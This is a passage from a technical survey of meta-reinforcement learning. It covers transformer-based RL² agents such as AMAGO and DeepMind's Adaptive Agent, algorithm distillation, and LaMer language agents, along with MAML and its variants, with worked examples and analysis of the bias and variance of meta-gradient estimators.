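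His remedy was T-Fixup, which shrinks some of the initial weights according to the number of layers, multiplying them by about 0.47 in a four-layer network. T-Fixup was crucial for the cheetah but made no difference to a robot arm whose reward depended on its distance from the target, because even random movements gave that agent useful feedback.

Melo trained the transformer with PPO on trials of two episodes and compared it with RL², MAML, VariBAD and PEARL, which infers the task and explores by posterior sampling. Averaged over three seeds, the transformer matched or beat the others on most problems. VariBAD did better at pushing an object, where the same observations fit many tasks. The transformer had the clearest lead outside the training distribution, when a cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 3 had to run at speeds from 3 to 4. It also scored highest on 45 kinds of robot-arm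 task, but Melo tested the agents on the kinds they had trained on, so this does not show that they could learn new ones.

Most of these problems need little memory. The cheetah learned fastest with a window of about five steps, because its speed and a single reward together narrow the target to at most two possibilities. The reaching arm benefited from windows of up to 50 steps, because each reward gives only the distance to the target, not the direction. Neither problem tests recall over long periods, which is what a transformer should do best.

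### AMAGO and memories of thousands of steps

In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) set out to train a transformer on whole trials of any length. Their agent is off-policy, so it also learns from stored trials that older versions of the policy collected. They had to solve three problems.

Off-policy agents usually use separate memory networks for the policy and the value estimate because sharing one tends to fail, as Ni and colleagues found. Running two networks takes more computation. Grigsby and colleagues made sharing work by combining the two objectives into one loss, keeping its terms on predictable scales, and preventing the policy's part of the loss from changing the value estimate. Each update then needs only one pass through one transformer.

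Attention could also destabilize training. When an agent learns to recall one exact step, the dot products between a few queries and keys become very large. Changes to the transformer's layers limited their size.

The third problem was discounting. Most methods use a discount factor of at most 0.99, which limits the planning horizon to about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps. AMAGO acts with a factor of at least 0.999, which gives a horizon of at least about 1,000 steps. It trains value estimates for many discount factors at once, so some provide a useful signal even when the longest-range estimates are still poor.

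Grigsby and colleagues tuned AMAGO on one environment of POPGym, a set of memory tests, and used the same settings on 38 others. On a scale where the worst earlier method in each environment scores 0 and the best scores 1, AMAGO averaged 0.95. In nine environments that depend heavily on recall, it scored 0.999, against 0.19 for an earlier GRU agent. That agent also used a different outer loop, so the gap isn't due to the transformer alone, but replacing AMAGO's transformer with a GRU in a sample of these environments showed that the transformer accounted for much of the gain. In another test, the agent had to use information from its first step at the end of the trial. AMAGO solved it at every length up to 10,000 steps, where the GPU ran out of memory.

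A long memory can be a disadvantage when the task doesn't need it. On several Meta-World problems, agents with different memory windows did about equally well on the training tasks, but those with longer windows did slightly worse on new tasks. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that a longer history makes overfitting easier when the range of tasks is small. They also observe that very few academic benchmarks require an agent to adapt over thousands of steps.

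### The Adaptive Agent: RL² on billions of tasks

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) greatly expanded the range of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives a description of its goal. Each task also has its own rules for how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube appear. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can use up an object it needs.

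AdA's training follows RL². Each trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds, in Duan and colleagues' terms (Bauer and colleagues swap "trial" and "episode"). The memory was a transformer that could also use stored results from earlier in the trial. The single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. The outer-loop algorithm, Muesli, also learns to predict rewards, values and actions a few steps ahead and uses these predictions in training. Bauer and colleagues therefore describe AdA as "model-based RL²", and its results are not evidence about purely model-free training.

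Most random XLand tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so AdA's training process chose tasks automatically. One method, no-op filtering, compared the agent's scores on each candidate task with those of a policy that did nothing, and kept the task only if the comparison suggested the agent could learn from it. The other, prioritised level replay, kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret in the last episode of a trial. These were tasks on which the agent still had much room to improve, even after it had time to adapt.

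For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained agent, a process called distillation.

When AdA had more episodes to learn in, its last-episode score rose on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The ability to adapt didn't reduce its performance on the first attempt, where it matched an agent trained only on single episodes. In one task that punished wrong combinations, it first tried different pairs of objects, then repeated the successful combination more efficiently. By the eighth episode, it performed nearly as well as a version of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks.

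Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly on most tasks. The absolute scores are less comparable, because the human players reported lag in the game. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which was very rare in AdA's training.

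Removing or changing parts of the method showed that several of them were essential:

| Part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | GRU, GRU with attention, and transformer, all of equal size | The GRU failed to adapt, while adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance |
| Choice of tasks | Random selection, no-op filtering and prioritised replay | Both automatic methods did far better than random selection, and prioritised replay did best |
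| Number of tasks | 200 million and 25 billion | More tasks raised scores, especially for the larger network |
| Distillation | Transformers with 23 million and 265 million parameters | The larger one did much worse without a teacher and better with one |
| Length of training trials | Up to 6 episodes and up to 24 | Only agents trained on longer trials kept improving after 13 episodes |

Each comparison used a single seed, although Bauer and colleagues report that results varied little between seeds. The last row is useful to anyone training a smaller agent. Extending the memory alone did not improve performance on long trials, because the agent had never been trained to use the extra memory. Extending the training trials helped even with the original memory, and doing both helped most.

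### In-context learning and algorithm distillation

Many researchers now call this kind of learning with fixed weights "in-context reinforcement learning", because the agent improves by using its history as context. Grigsby and colleagues use the term for methods that are, in practice, variants of RL². But an agent can acquire the same ability without being trained to maximise reward.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate learning. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final skill. The transformer then learned to predict each action $a_t$ from the history before it, $h_{t-1}$, and the current observation $o_t$:

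$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ numbers the recorded tasks. Because behaviour improves over the course of each history, accurate prediction requires the network to work out what a slightly better policy would do next. The history it sees must therefore span several episodes. On a new task, the network fills its context with its own experience and continues to improve.

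Unlike RL², algorithm distillation never interacts with its training tasks. Its training signal contains the correct answer at every step, which makes it easier to learn from than reward. The drawback is that the trained model reproduces the behavior of the algorithm it imitates, including how that algorithm explores.

Those habits can help on unfamiliar tasks. Laskin and colleagues compared distillation with RL² on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, and in one test the even-numbered arms were. Both methods did well on familiar bandits, but distillation did better after the switch, probably because RL² had learned to favour the more rewarding odd arms, while distillation copied UCB, which has no such preference. A network that imitated only expert behaviour did badly in both tests, since expert recordings contain no learning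 to copy. Replacing RL²'s LSTM with a transformer brought no general advantage over 100 pulls.

Training on reward is better when the agent must adapt quickly. Grigsby and colleagues compared AMAGO, which trains on reward, with algorithm distillation in a dark room where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. AMAGO could learn to solve the task within whatever time its trials allowed. Algorithm distillation could adapt only as fast as the learning in its recorded histories, and it took several thousand steps longer.

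Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, argue that the distilled network performs posterior sampling. It infers which task $M$ it is in from the history $x_t$, then acts as the source algorithm would in that task:

$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

The equation is correct, but the source algorithm doesn't know the task either. It chooses its actions from the history alone, so with the full history, $P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$ is the same for every $M$, and the network only needs to copy the algorithm. Inferring the task becomes useful when part of the history is missing.

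Parts of the history are usually missing, because complete histories are too long for a transformer. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes that histories can run to millions of steps, and uses Mamba, a network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. Ma and colleagues combine attention with recurrence. Their network attends to recent steps in full, and when its window fills up, it compresses older steps into a fixed number of values, which it updates through a gate like a GRU's.

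The compressed memory was tested on bandits with an interruption: 50 pulls, then a stretch of random actions without reward, then 50 more pulls on the same arms. A transformer with a short window lost the information from the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. One with a long window handled interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but performed much worse at 100 and 200. The compressed memory still matched UCB at both lengths.

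The choice of recorded histories also affects what the network learns. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that if tasks never change within these histories, the network may learn to keep relying on behaviour that worked long ago, even after the task has changed.

### Language-model agents with several attempts

A language model already has a suitable memory, since it can read a record of its earlier attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* describes LaMer, a method that trains the model to use that record. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The record and the reflection stay in its context.

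LaMer keeps the central parts of RL²: memory that lasts from one attempt to the next, a policy gradient that credits early actions for later success, and fixed weights at test time. Unlike RL², it starts from a pretrained model, stores its memory as text, and ends the trial as soon as the agent succeeds. It also discounts rewards between attempts, by a factor of 0.6 in most experiments, so success on the third attempt is worth 0.36 as much as success on the first.

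The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper, and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts. GiGPO was the best of four ordinary RL methods, which trained on independent attempts.

| | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with reflection | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
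| GiGPO | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

LaMer solved far more tasks than GiGPO within three attempts, but on Minesweeper and Webshop it did worse on the first attempt. This trade is sensible under LaMer's objective. If a success is worth 1 point and we ignore discounting within attempts, LaMer's Minesweeper results are worth 60.4 points per 100 tasks and GiGPO's are worth 53.8. For a user who allows only one attempt, GiGPO is the better choice on those two problems.

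Hoppmann and Scholz caution that it is hard to tell how much of what large models can do is genuine meta-learning. The untrained model is a useful control here. On Sokoban, trying again took it from 6.8% to 12.9%, and reflecting on its failures helped no more than that. The ability to learn from earlier attempts therefore came mainly from the training.

LaMer's performance depended heavily on what it kept in memory. With only the record of past attempts, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles, fewer than GiGPO. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%, and this short memory did better than keeping both on all three problems. The player can see everything in Sokoban, so the reflections must have helped the agent correct its own planning mistakes. In RL²'s bandits and mazes, by contrast, the memory mainly stores facts about the task.

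LaMer also did better than ordinary RL on unfamiliar kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents trained on four kinds of chore and then tried two new ones. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that required cooling an object and 50.2% of those that required moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. Both methods used the same number of attempts in training, but LaMer took about twice as long because each attempt had to wait for the one before it. LaMer learns from its own attempts in an environment that responds to its actions, whereas other researchers have applied similar ideas to single-answer mathematics problems or trained models on recorded exploration.

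## Training an initialization with MAML

MAML's outer loop looks for starting weights that perform well after a policy-gradient step, even if they perform badly before it. In one experiment with a simulated cheetah, a single step raised the average return from −51 to 293. The method is much less reliable when rewards are rare, because the first step is then based on little reward information.

### The algorithm

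Finn and colleagues describe MAML in terms of a loss to minimise. In RL, the loss $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ is the negative of the policy's expected return in task $i$. A rollout is one recorded episode. Each round of meta-training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. In each task, collect a set of rollouts with the starting weights $\theta$.
3. Use these rollouts to take a policy-gradient step, separately for each task, with inner step size $\alpha$:
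$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$
4. Collect new rollouts in each task with its adapted weights $\phi_i$.
5. Use the new rollouts to update the starting weights, with outer step size $\beta$, then discard the adapted weights:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\phi_i)$$

The agent needs new rollouts in step 4 because policy-gradient methods are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data that the current policy collected. Meta-testing applies steps 2 and 3 to a new task. The agent can repeat these steps any number of times, with new rollouts each time.

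### Differentiating through the inner step

The gradient in step 5 is the meta-gradient. It measures how the loss after adaptation depends on the weights before adaptation, so it has to pass through the inner step. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\phi_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\phi_i), \qquad H_i = \nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives (not the number of episodes, for which $H$ stood earlier). The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\phi_i)$ gives the direction in which the adapted weights should move. The factor $(I - \alpha H_i)$ accounts for how far they move when the starting weights do. If the loss has curvature $c$ in some direction, shifting $\theta$ by a small amount $\delta$ in that direction shifts $\phi_i$ by only $(1-\alpha c)\delta$, because the inner step cancels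 the rest.

With several inner steps, the meta-gradient contains a product of such factors, one per step. This product resembles the one that makes recurrent networks hard to train over long trials, but it is much shorter because MAML takes only a few inner steps.

A policy with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries. The formula uses only the product of this matrix with one vector, which an extra backward pass through the network can compute without building the matrix. First-order MAML skips this pass by replacing $(I - \alpha H_i)$ with $I$. It still evaluates the gradient at the adapted weights, unlike joint pretraining, which trains a single policy on all the tasks without adapting it to any of them.

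The derivation treats each loss as a known function. In RL the agent has to estimate the loss from its own rollouts, which makes the meta-gradient noisy and, in many implementations, biased.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose the policy has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4(\theta-1)^2$$

The best weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B. B's loss is four times as curved. With an inner step size of 0.2, one step gives

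$$\phi_A = 0.8\,\theta, \qquad \phi_B - 1 = 0.2\,(\theta - 1)$$

The step therefore covers 80% of the distance to the solution of B but only 20% of the distance to the solution of A.

Joint pretraining minimises $\mathcal{L}_A(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$. The gradient $\theta + 4(\theta-1)$ is zero at $\theta = 0.8$.

First-order MAML sums the gradients at the adapted weights. These gradients are $0.8\theta$ for A and $4 \times 0.2(\theta-1) = 0.8(\theta-1)$ for B, and they cancel at $\theta = 0.5$.

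Full MAML multiplies each of these gradients by its factor $1 - \alpha c$, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The sum $0.64\theta + 0.16(\theta-1)$ is zero at $\theta = 0.2$.

| | Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Loss on A after it | Loss on B after it | Summed loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pretraining | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
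| Full MAML | 0.2 | 1.300 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.064 |

Full MAML's weight has the highest loss of the three before adaptation but the lowest after one step, when its loss is less than a third of that from joint pretraining. The weight starts close to the solution of task A, where the inner step makes little progress, and farther from the solution of task B, where the inner step covers the longer distance.

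### Which tasks the starting weights favour

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved that the same pattern holds in multi-task linear regression. When each task has the same curvature $c_i$ in every direction and enough data for an accurate inner step, the best starting point is a weighted average of the tasks' solutions. Joint pretraining weights each solution by $c_i$, while full MAML weights it by $c_i(1-\alpha c_i)^2$. One factor of $(1-\alpha c_i)$ comes from the inner step reducing the error, and the other comes from differentiating through that step. First-order MAML omits the second factor, so it weights each solution by $c_i(1-\alpha c_i)$.

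MAML doesn't always gain much from this. If all tasks have the same curvature, both methods choose the same starting point. Adaptation to a task can also be too slow for that task to influence the starting point. If A's curvature in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, full MAML would start at 0.94, close to B's solution, because A's loss would be almost flat and therefore low from almost any starting point.

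The positions of the solutions matter too. In an environment with equal numbers of slow and fast tasks, let $R$ be the distance between the centres of the two groups of solutions, and let $r$ be the variance of the slow tasks' solutions. Collins and colleagues found that, when the slow tasks are much slower but not impossibly slow, the remaining error after one step is larger for joint pretraining by a factor of about

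$$1 + \frac{R^2}{r}$$

MAML helps most when the slow tasks resemble each other and differ from the fast ones. If the slow tasks' solutions are far apart, no single initialization can be close to all of them.

Image classification gave similar results. In one test, when hard tasks made up 50% of training, MAML scored 17.9% on new hard tasks, against 8.6% for joint pretraining. When they made up only 1%, MAML scored 11.8%, against 8.2%. Researchers who care about a rare kind of task that adapts slowly should therefore sample it more often during meta-training. None of these experiments involved RL, where noise in the inner gradient could change which tasks adapt slowly.

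### Finn and colleagues' RL experiments

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a point moving in a plane and on the simulated cheetah and ant. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and no memory. The inner loop used REINFORCE with a simple value estimate, fitted separately for each task, and the outer loop used TRPO. TRPO normally needs second derivatives, and computing them through the inner step would have required third derivatives, so Finn and colleagues approximated TRPO's second derivatives numerically.

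| | What varied between tasks | Reward | Rollouts per gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Goal position in a unit square | Negative squared distance to the goal | 20 in training, 40 in testing |
| Cheetah, speed | Target speed from 0 to 2 | Negative difference from the target | 20 |
| Ant, speed | Target speed from 0 to 3 | Negative difference from the target, plus a bonus for continuing | 20 |
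| Cheetah, direction | Forwards or backwards | Speed in the required direction | 20 |
| Ant, direction | Forwards or backwards | Speed in the required direction | 40 |

Meta-training ran for up to 500 rounds, each using 20 tasks for 2D navigation or 40 for the robot problems. Robot episodes lasted 200 time steps, so 20 rollouts gave the agent 4,000 time steps of experience for each update. Training used one inner gradient step with $\alpha = 0.1$. In testing, the agent took several gradient steps, and halving the step size after the first one improved the results.

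Finn and colleagues compared MAML with three baselines. The first was a policy trained on all the tasks together and then adapted by gradient steps, and the second was a policy adapted from random weights. They tuned the step sizes of both by hand for each problem. The third was an oracle that received the goal position, speed or direction as input.

MAML adapted much faster than pretraining or random initialisation. Most of its improvement came in the first step:

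| Average return after | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Cheetah, direction | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |

The continued improvement shows that the starting weights were not useful only for the single step used in training.

Pretraining was sometimes worse than random initialisation. The direction problems show why it can fail. Running forwards at speed $v$ earns $v$ in one task and $-v$ in the other. Ignoring any other reward terms, every policy without access to the task therefore has an average return of zero, so joint training has nothing to improve. MAML's objective distinguishes between policies because it measures their returns after they have adapted to one direction.

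These are simple tests of adaptation. The direction problems have only two tasks each, so the agent faced no new tasks in testing. The speed problems are a better test because the targets vary continuously, but their rewards still give useful feedback at every step.

### The evidence for first-order MAML

The often-quoted finding that first-order MAML does about as well as full MAML comes from image classification, not RL. On MiniImagenet, a standard image benchmark for learning from few examples, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07% accuracy for the first-order version and 48.70% for the full one with one example per class, and 63.15% and 63.11% with five. Both differences are well within the margins of error. Dropping the second derivatives made the network's computation about 33% faster.

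Finn and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives may be small because their ReLU networks are almost linear over short distances. This can only be part of the explanation, because a linear model can still have a curved loss. For example, the one-parameter example is equivalent to linear regression, yet the two versions of MAML settle at different starting weights.

The result also depends on what the inner loop adapts. In a variant called CAVIA, the first-order version was about two percentage points less accurate than the full one on the same images. Anyone using first-order MAML to save computation in RL should therefore first compare it with the full version on a small problem.

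### Adapting part of the network

MAML's inner loop can change every weight in the network, but changing only the last layer often works almost as well. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) trained image classifiers with MAML and then prevented the inner loop from changing any layer except the last. With one example per class, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3%, because the earlier layers already computed features that suited the new tasks.

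They then developed ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), which adapts only the last layer in both training and testing. Each training round ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML's on average, and adaptation at test time ran 4.1 times as fast. In RL, ANIL did at least as well as MAML on three of the original problems:

| Average return | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | −20.3 | −20.1 |
| Cheetah, speed | −139.0 | −120.9 |
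| Cheetah, direction | 170.4 | 363.2 |

The large difference in the last row is less convincing than it looks, because MAML scored far below the 293 that Finn and colleagues had reported after one step. The comparison used only three random seeds, and a weak reproduction of MAML could account for much of the gap. The results still show that changing the whole network was unnecessary on these problems. They may be weak evidence about harder problems, since Stadie and colleagues point out that even a linear policy can solve the half-cheetah.

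CAVIA (fast context adaptation via meta-learning) goes further and adapts none of the network's ordinary weights. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, gave the policy an additional input, a short list of numbers called a context vector. The vector $\phi$ starts at zero in every task, and the inner loop changes only this vector:

$$\phi_i = 0 - \alpha \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_i(\phi, \theta)\big|_{\phi=0}$$

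The outer loop trains the shared weights $\theta$ by differentiating through this update, as in MAML. After meta-training, $\theta$ stays fixed, and the policies for different tasks differ only in their context vectors.

A regression problem shows that the vector stores what varies between tasks. The network had to fit sine curves that differed in height and phase. Its error was 0.84 with one context number and 0.21 with two, one for each property that varied. Adding more numbers barely helped. MAML's error was 0.33, or 0.23 at best with additional inputs to adapt.

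CAVIA is also less sensitive to the inner step size. On the sine curves, Zintgraf and colleagues tried step sizes from $10^{-6}$ to 10. CAVIA performed well over a wide range and MAML only over a narrow one. The reason is that the outer loop can compensate for a bad choice. Let $W$ be the weights that connect the context vector to the first layer, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at that layer. The inner step changes the vector by $-\alpha W^\top g$, which changes the layer's input by

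$$-\alpha W W^\top g$$

If $\alpha$ is ten times too large, the outer loop can compensate by shrinking $W$ to about a third of its size. MAML can't rescale its updates as easily, because the weights it adapts also determine what the policy does before the update.

In their RL experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues reused the two cheetah problems. CAVIA adapted 50 parameters, while MAML adapted more than 10,000. CAVIA performed better on both problems after one step, although MAML caught up on the speed problem after three.

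Finn and colleagues had earlier tried a context vector on the cheetah direction problem without success. The average return fell from −40 before adaptation to −44 after one step. Unlike CAVIA, their version learned the vector's starting values, and Zintgraf and colleagues found that learning them made the sine-curve results more sensitive to the step size. CAVIA also used an inner step size of 10 in RL, a hundred times larger than Finn and colleagues used for MAML. Either difference could explain why CAVIA succeeded.

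Adapting fewer parameters reduces the risk of overfitting to a handful of rollouts, but it also limits what the agent can learn, because a context vector can only select among behaviours that the shared weights already support. MAML is the safer choice if new tasks may require a behaviour that no training task needed.

### Bad step sizes and noisy gradients

The inner step size affects the starting weights as well as the adaptation. In the one-parameter example, a step size of 0.01 moves full MAML's starting weight to 0.79, almost the same as joint pretraining's. Returns that hardly change after adaptation are a sign that the step size is too small.

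If the step size is too large, the inner step overshoots the solution. This happens on task B at a step size of 0.3, so increasing $\theta$ decreases $\phi_B$. Full MAML accounts for this reversal, and $\theta$ settles at about 0.25. First-order MAML updates $\theta$ as if $\phi_B$ always moved in the same direction, so $\theta$ diverges when the step size exceeds about 0.29. At 0.5 or more, repeated inner steps on B no longer approach the solution.

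Measuring the return after one step for several values of $\alpha$ will reveal either problem. Another remedy is to let the outer loop learn the step size. Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) found in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* that learning a separate step size for each adapted parameter was crucial in their variant of MAML.

Too few rollouts can look like a bad step size. The noise in the gradient estimate falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the noise of a 20-rollout estimate takes 80. Beck and colleagues note that a REINFORCE step can even make the policy worse. One check is to adapt to the same task several times from the same starting weights, with different rollouts each time. If the resulting policies perform very differently, the gradient is too noisy.

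### Tasks on which adaptation does harm

Adaptation can lower the return on some tasks even when it raises the average. In *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Deleu and Bengio (2018) repeated the original robot experiments and examined the tasks separately. One gradient step clearly lowered the return for target speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 with the cheetah and 0.6 to 1.6 with the ant, all within the training range.

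The starting policy already performed best at these speeds, and Deleu and Bengio attribute the harm to this specialisation. The form of the reward may also contribute, because when the penalty is the absolute difference between actual and target speed, its slope is the same near the target as far from it. If a typical step changes the speed by 0.5, it will overshoot and do harm whenever the starting speed is within 0.25 of the target.

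MAML's objective permits this because it includes only the return after the step and averages over tasks. Deleu and Bengio tried adding a constraint that adaptation should improve every task with high probability, but it did not reduce the problem much in early experiments. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the same effect in a simulated humanoid that had to run in different directions, and its method of choosing training tasks did not help either. A simple precaution is to compare the returns before and after adaptation on each task and keep the starting policy where it did better, though this requires extra rollouts.

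### Sparse rewards and weak exploration

With sparse rewards, all of the rollouts may miss the goal, which makes the inner gradient zero and leaves the starting weights unchanged. A policy that reaches the goal in 1% of episodes has a probability of $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, of missing it in all 20 rollouts. An inner gradient of exactly zero on many tasks is a sign of this problem, and taking a larger step doesn't fix it.

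Adding random noise to actions is a poor way to find a distant goal. Gupta and colleagues point out that MAML's policy draws new noise at every step, so the agent in effect keeps changing course. After 100 steps in independent random directions, an agent is typically about 10 step lengths from where it started, compared with 100 if it had kept to one random direction.

Their method, MAESN, instead draws a random vector once per episode and gives it to the policy as an input at every step. The outer loop trains the policy to turn different vectors into different coherent behaviours, such as walking to different places. In a new task, the inner loop adapts the mean and spread of the vector's distribution. Adapting the policy's weights as well made training harder and did not improve the results.

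Gupta and colleagues tested MAESN with a wheeled robot, an ant and a robotic hand, using 100 training tasks for each. The wheeled robot and the ant had to find an invisible goal, and the hand had to discover which of several blocks to push to a visible one. In testing, the agent received a reward only for success, but in meta-training all the meta-learning methods received a reward based on distance, because otherwise the outer loop would also have lacked feedback. MAESN learned faster than MAML on all three problems and was the only method that adapted effectively with the ant. On many tasks, RL from scratch eventually did about as well as the earlier meta-learning methods, so the distance rewards weren't enough to teach MAML to explore.

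Part of the problem is that the usual implementation of MAML gives the starting policy no credit for collecting useful data. Stadie and colleagues point out that it treats the first rollouts as given, even though the starting policy chose the actions in them. If an action earns no reward itself but leads to a much better update, the outer loop doesn't make that action more likely. Their version, E-MAML, adds a term that reinforces the actions in the first rollouts according to the returns after adaptation. It learned faster than MAML on Krazy World and reached a similar final score, and it did better in mazes. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), E-MAML explores better than the original implementation but has difficulty determining which individual actions deserve credit.

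## Estimating MAML's gradient when the policy collects its own data

In image classification, the data for MAML's inner step come from a fixed dataset. In RL, the starting policy collects the data, so changing the starting weights changes both where the inner step begins and which rollouts it uses. A meta-gradient estimate that ignores the change in rollouts gives the agent no credit for collecting useful data, but one that includes it exactly can be too noisy to train with. The estimators that have worked best in practice are somewhat biased but less noisy.

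### The two parts of the gradient

With returns in place of losses, an inner step on $N$ rollouts $\tau_i$ with returns $R_i$ is

$$\phi = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i u_i, \qquad u_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction $u_i$ makes the actions in rollout $i$ more likely. Let $V(\phi)$ be the expected return of the adapted policy. The outer loop maximises the average of $V(\phi)$ over all the batches that the starting policy might collect. Both $\phi$ and the probability of each batch depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

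$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\Big(I + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i R_i \nabla_\theta u_i\Big)\nabla V(\phi)}_{\text{direct part}} + \underbrace{V(\phi)\sum_i u_i}_{\text{sampling correction}}\Big]$$

The direct part is the ordinary policy gradient of the adapted policy, backpropagated through the inner step. The sampling correction makes the first rollouts more likely when the policy adapted from them does well. Maruan Al-Shedivat and colleagues showed in 2017 that with several inner steps, each earlier batch adds a correction. RL² needs no separate correction because its policy gradient covers the whole trial and credits early actions with later rewards.

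A two-armed bandit shows what the correction contributes. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The starting policy pulls arm 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta}) = 0.8$, and the agent adapts after a single pull with $\alpha = 2$. If arm 1 is good, a successful first pull raises the probability of choosing it from 0.80 to 0.86. If arm 2 is good, a successful first pull raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.55. Trying arm 2 is therefore much more useful for adaptation, so the starting policy should try it more often. The exact gradient is −0.055, with −0.031 from the direct part and −0.024 from the correction, so dropping the correction removes over 40% of the gradient towards arm 2.

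### The original implementation and E-MAML

Finn and colleagues' original code omitted the correction by accident. Automatic differentiation software treats stored rollouts as constants, so differentiating through the inner step produces only the direct part. This estimate takes little compute and has relatively little noise.

E-MAML adds this correction. Stadie and colleagues derived it by writing the average over the first rollouts explicitly and differentiating that too. They hoped the starting policy would learn to give up reward in its first rollouts to get a better update, but called this interpretation an open question.

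The correction makes the estimate noisier. The direct part averages over the $N$ rollouts, but the correction adds up $N$ random terms and multiplies the sum by one number. Tang (2021), in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the variance of the unbiased estimate can grow in proportion to $N$, so collecting more data can make the meta-gradient less accurate even though it makes the inner step more accurate.

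Tang's test problem is small enough to work out exactly. The aim is to choose $\theta$ to maximise the expected value of $-(\bar X - 1)^2$, where $\bar X$ is the mean of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. At $\theta = 0$ the true gradient is 2. The table gives the standard deviations of three estimates of this gradient, the last being Tang's biased alternative.

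| | $N=1$ | $N=20$ | $N=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimate | 5.5 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Unbiased estimate with a baseline of −1 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Linearised estimate | 8.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

Subtracting a fixed baseline from the result stops the growth here. It helps less in RL, because the agent must also estimate $V(\phi)$ from limited rollouts, and the sum magnifies the error in that estimate. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) showed that fitting a value estimate to the inner loop's own rollouts biases the correction, so the baseline must come from separate data.

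They also point out that E-MAML implementations divide the correction by the number of rollouts, a step the original paper doesn't justify. With 20 rollouts, the correction has a twentieth of its proper weight. This reduces the noise but makes the estimate biased.

### Krazy World and the mazes

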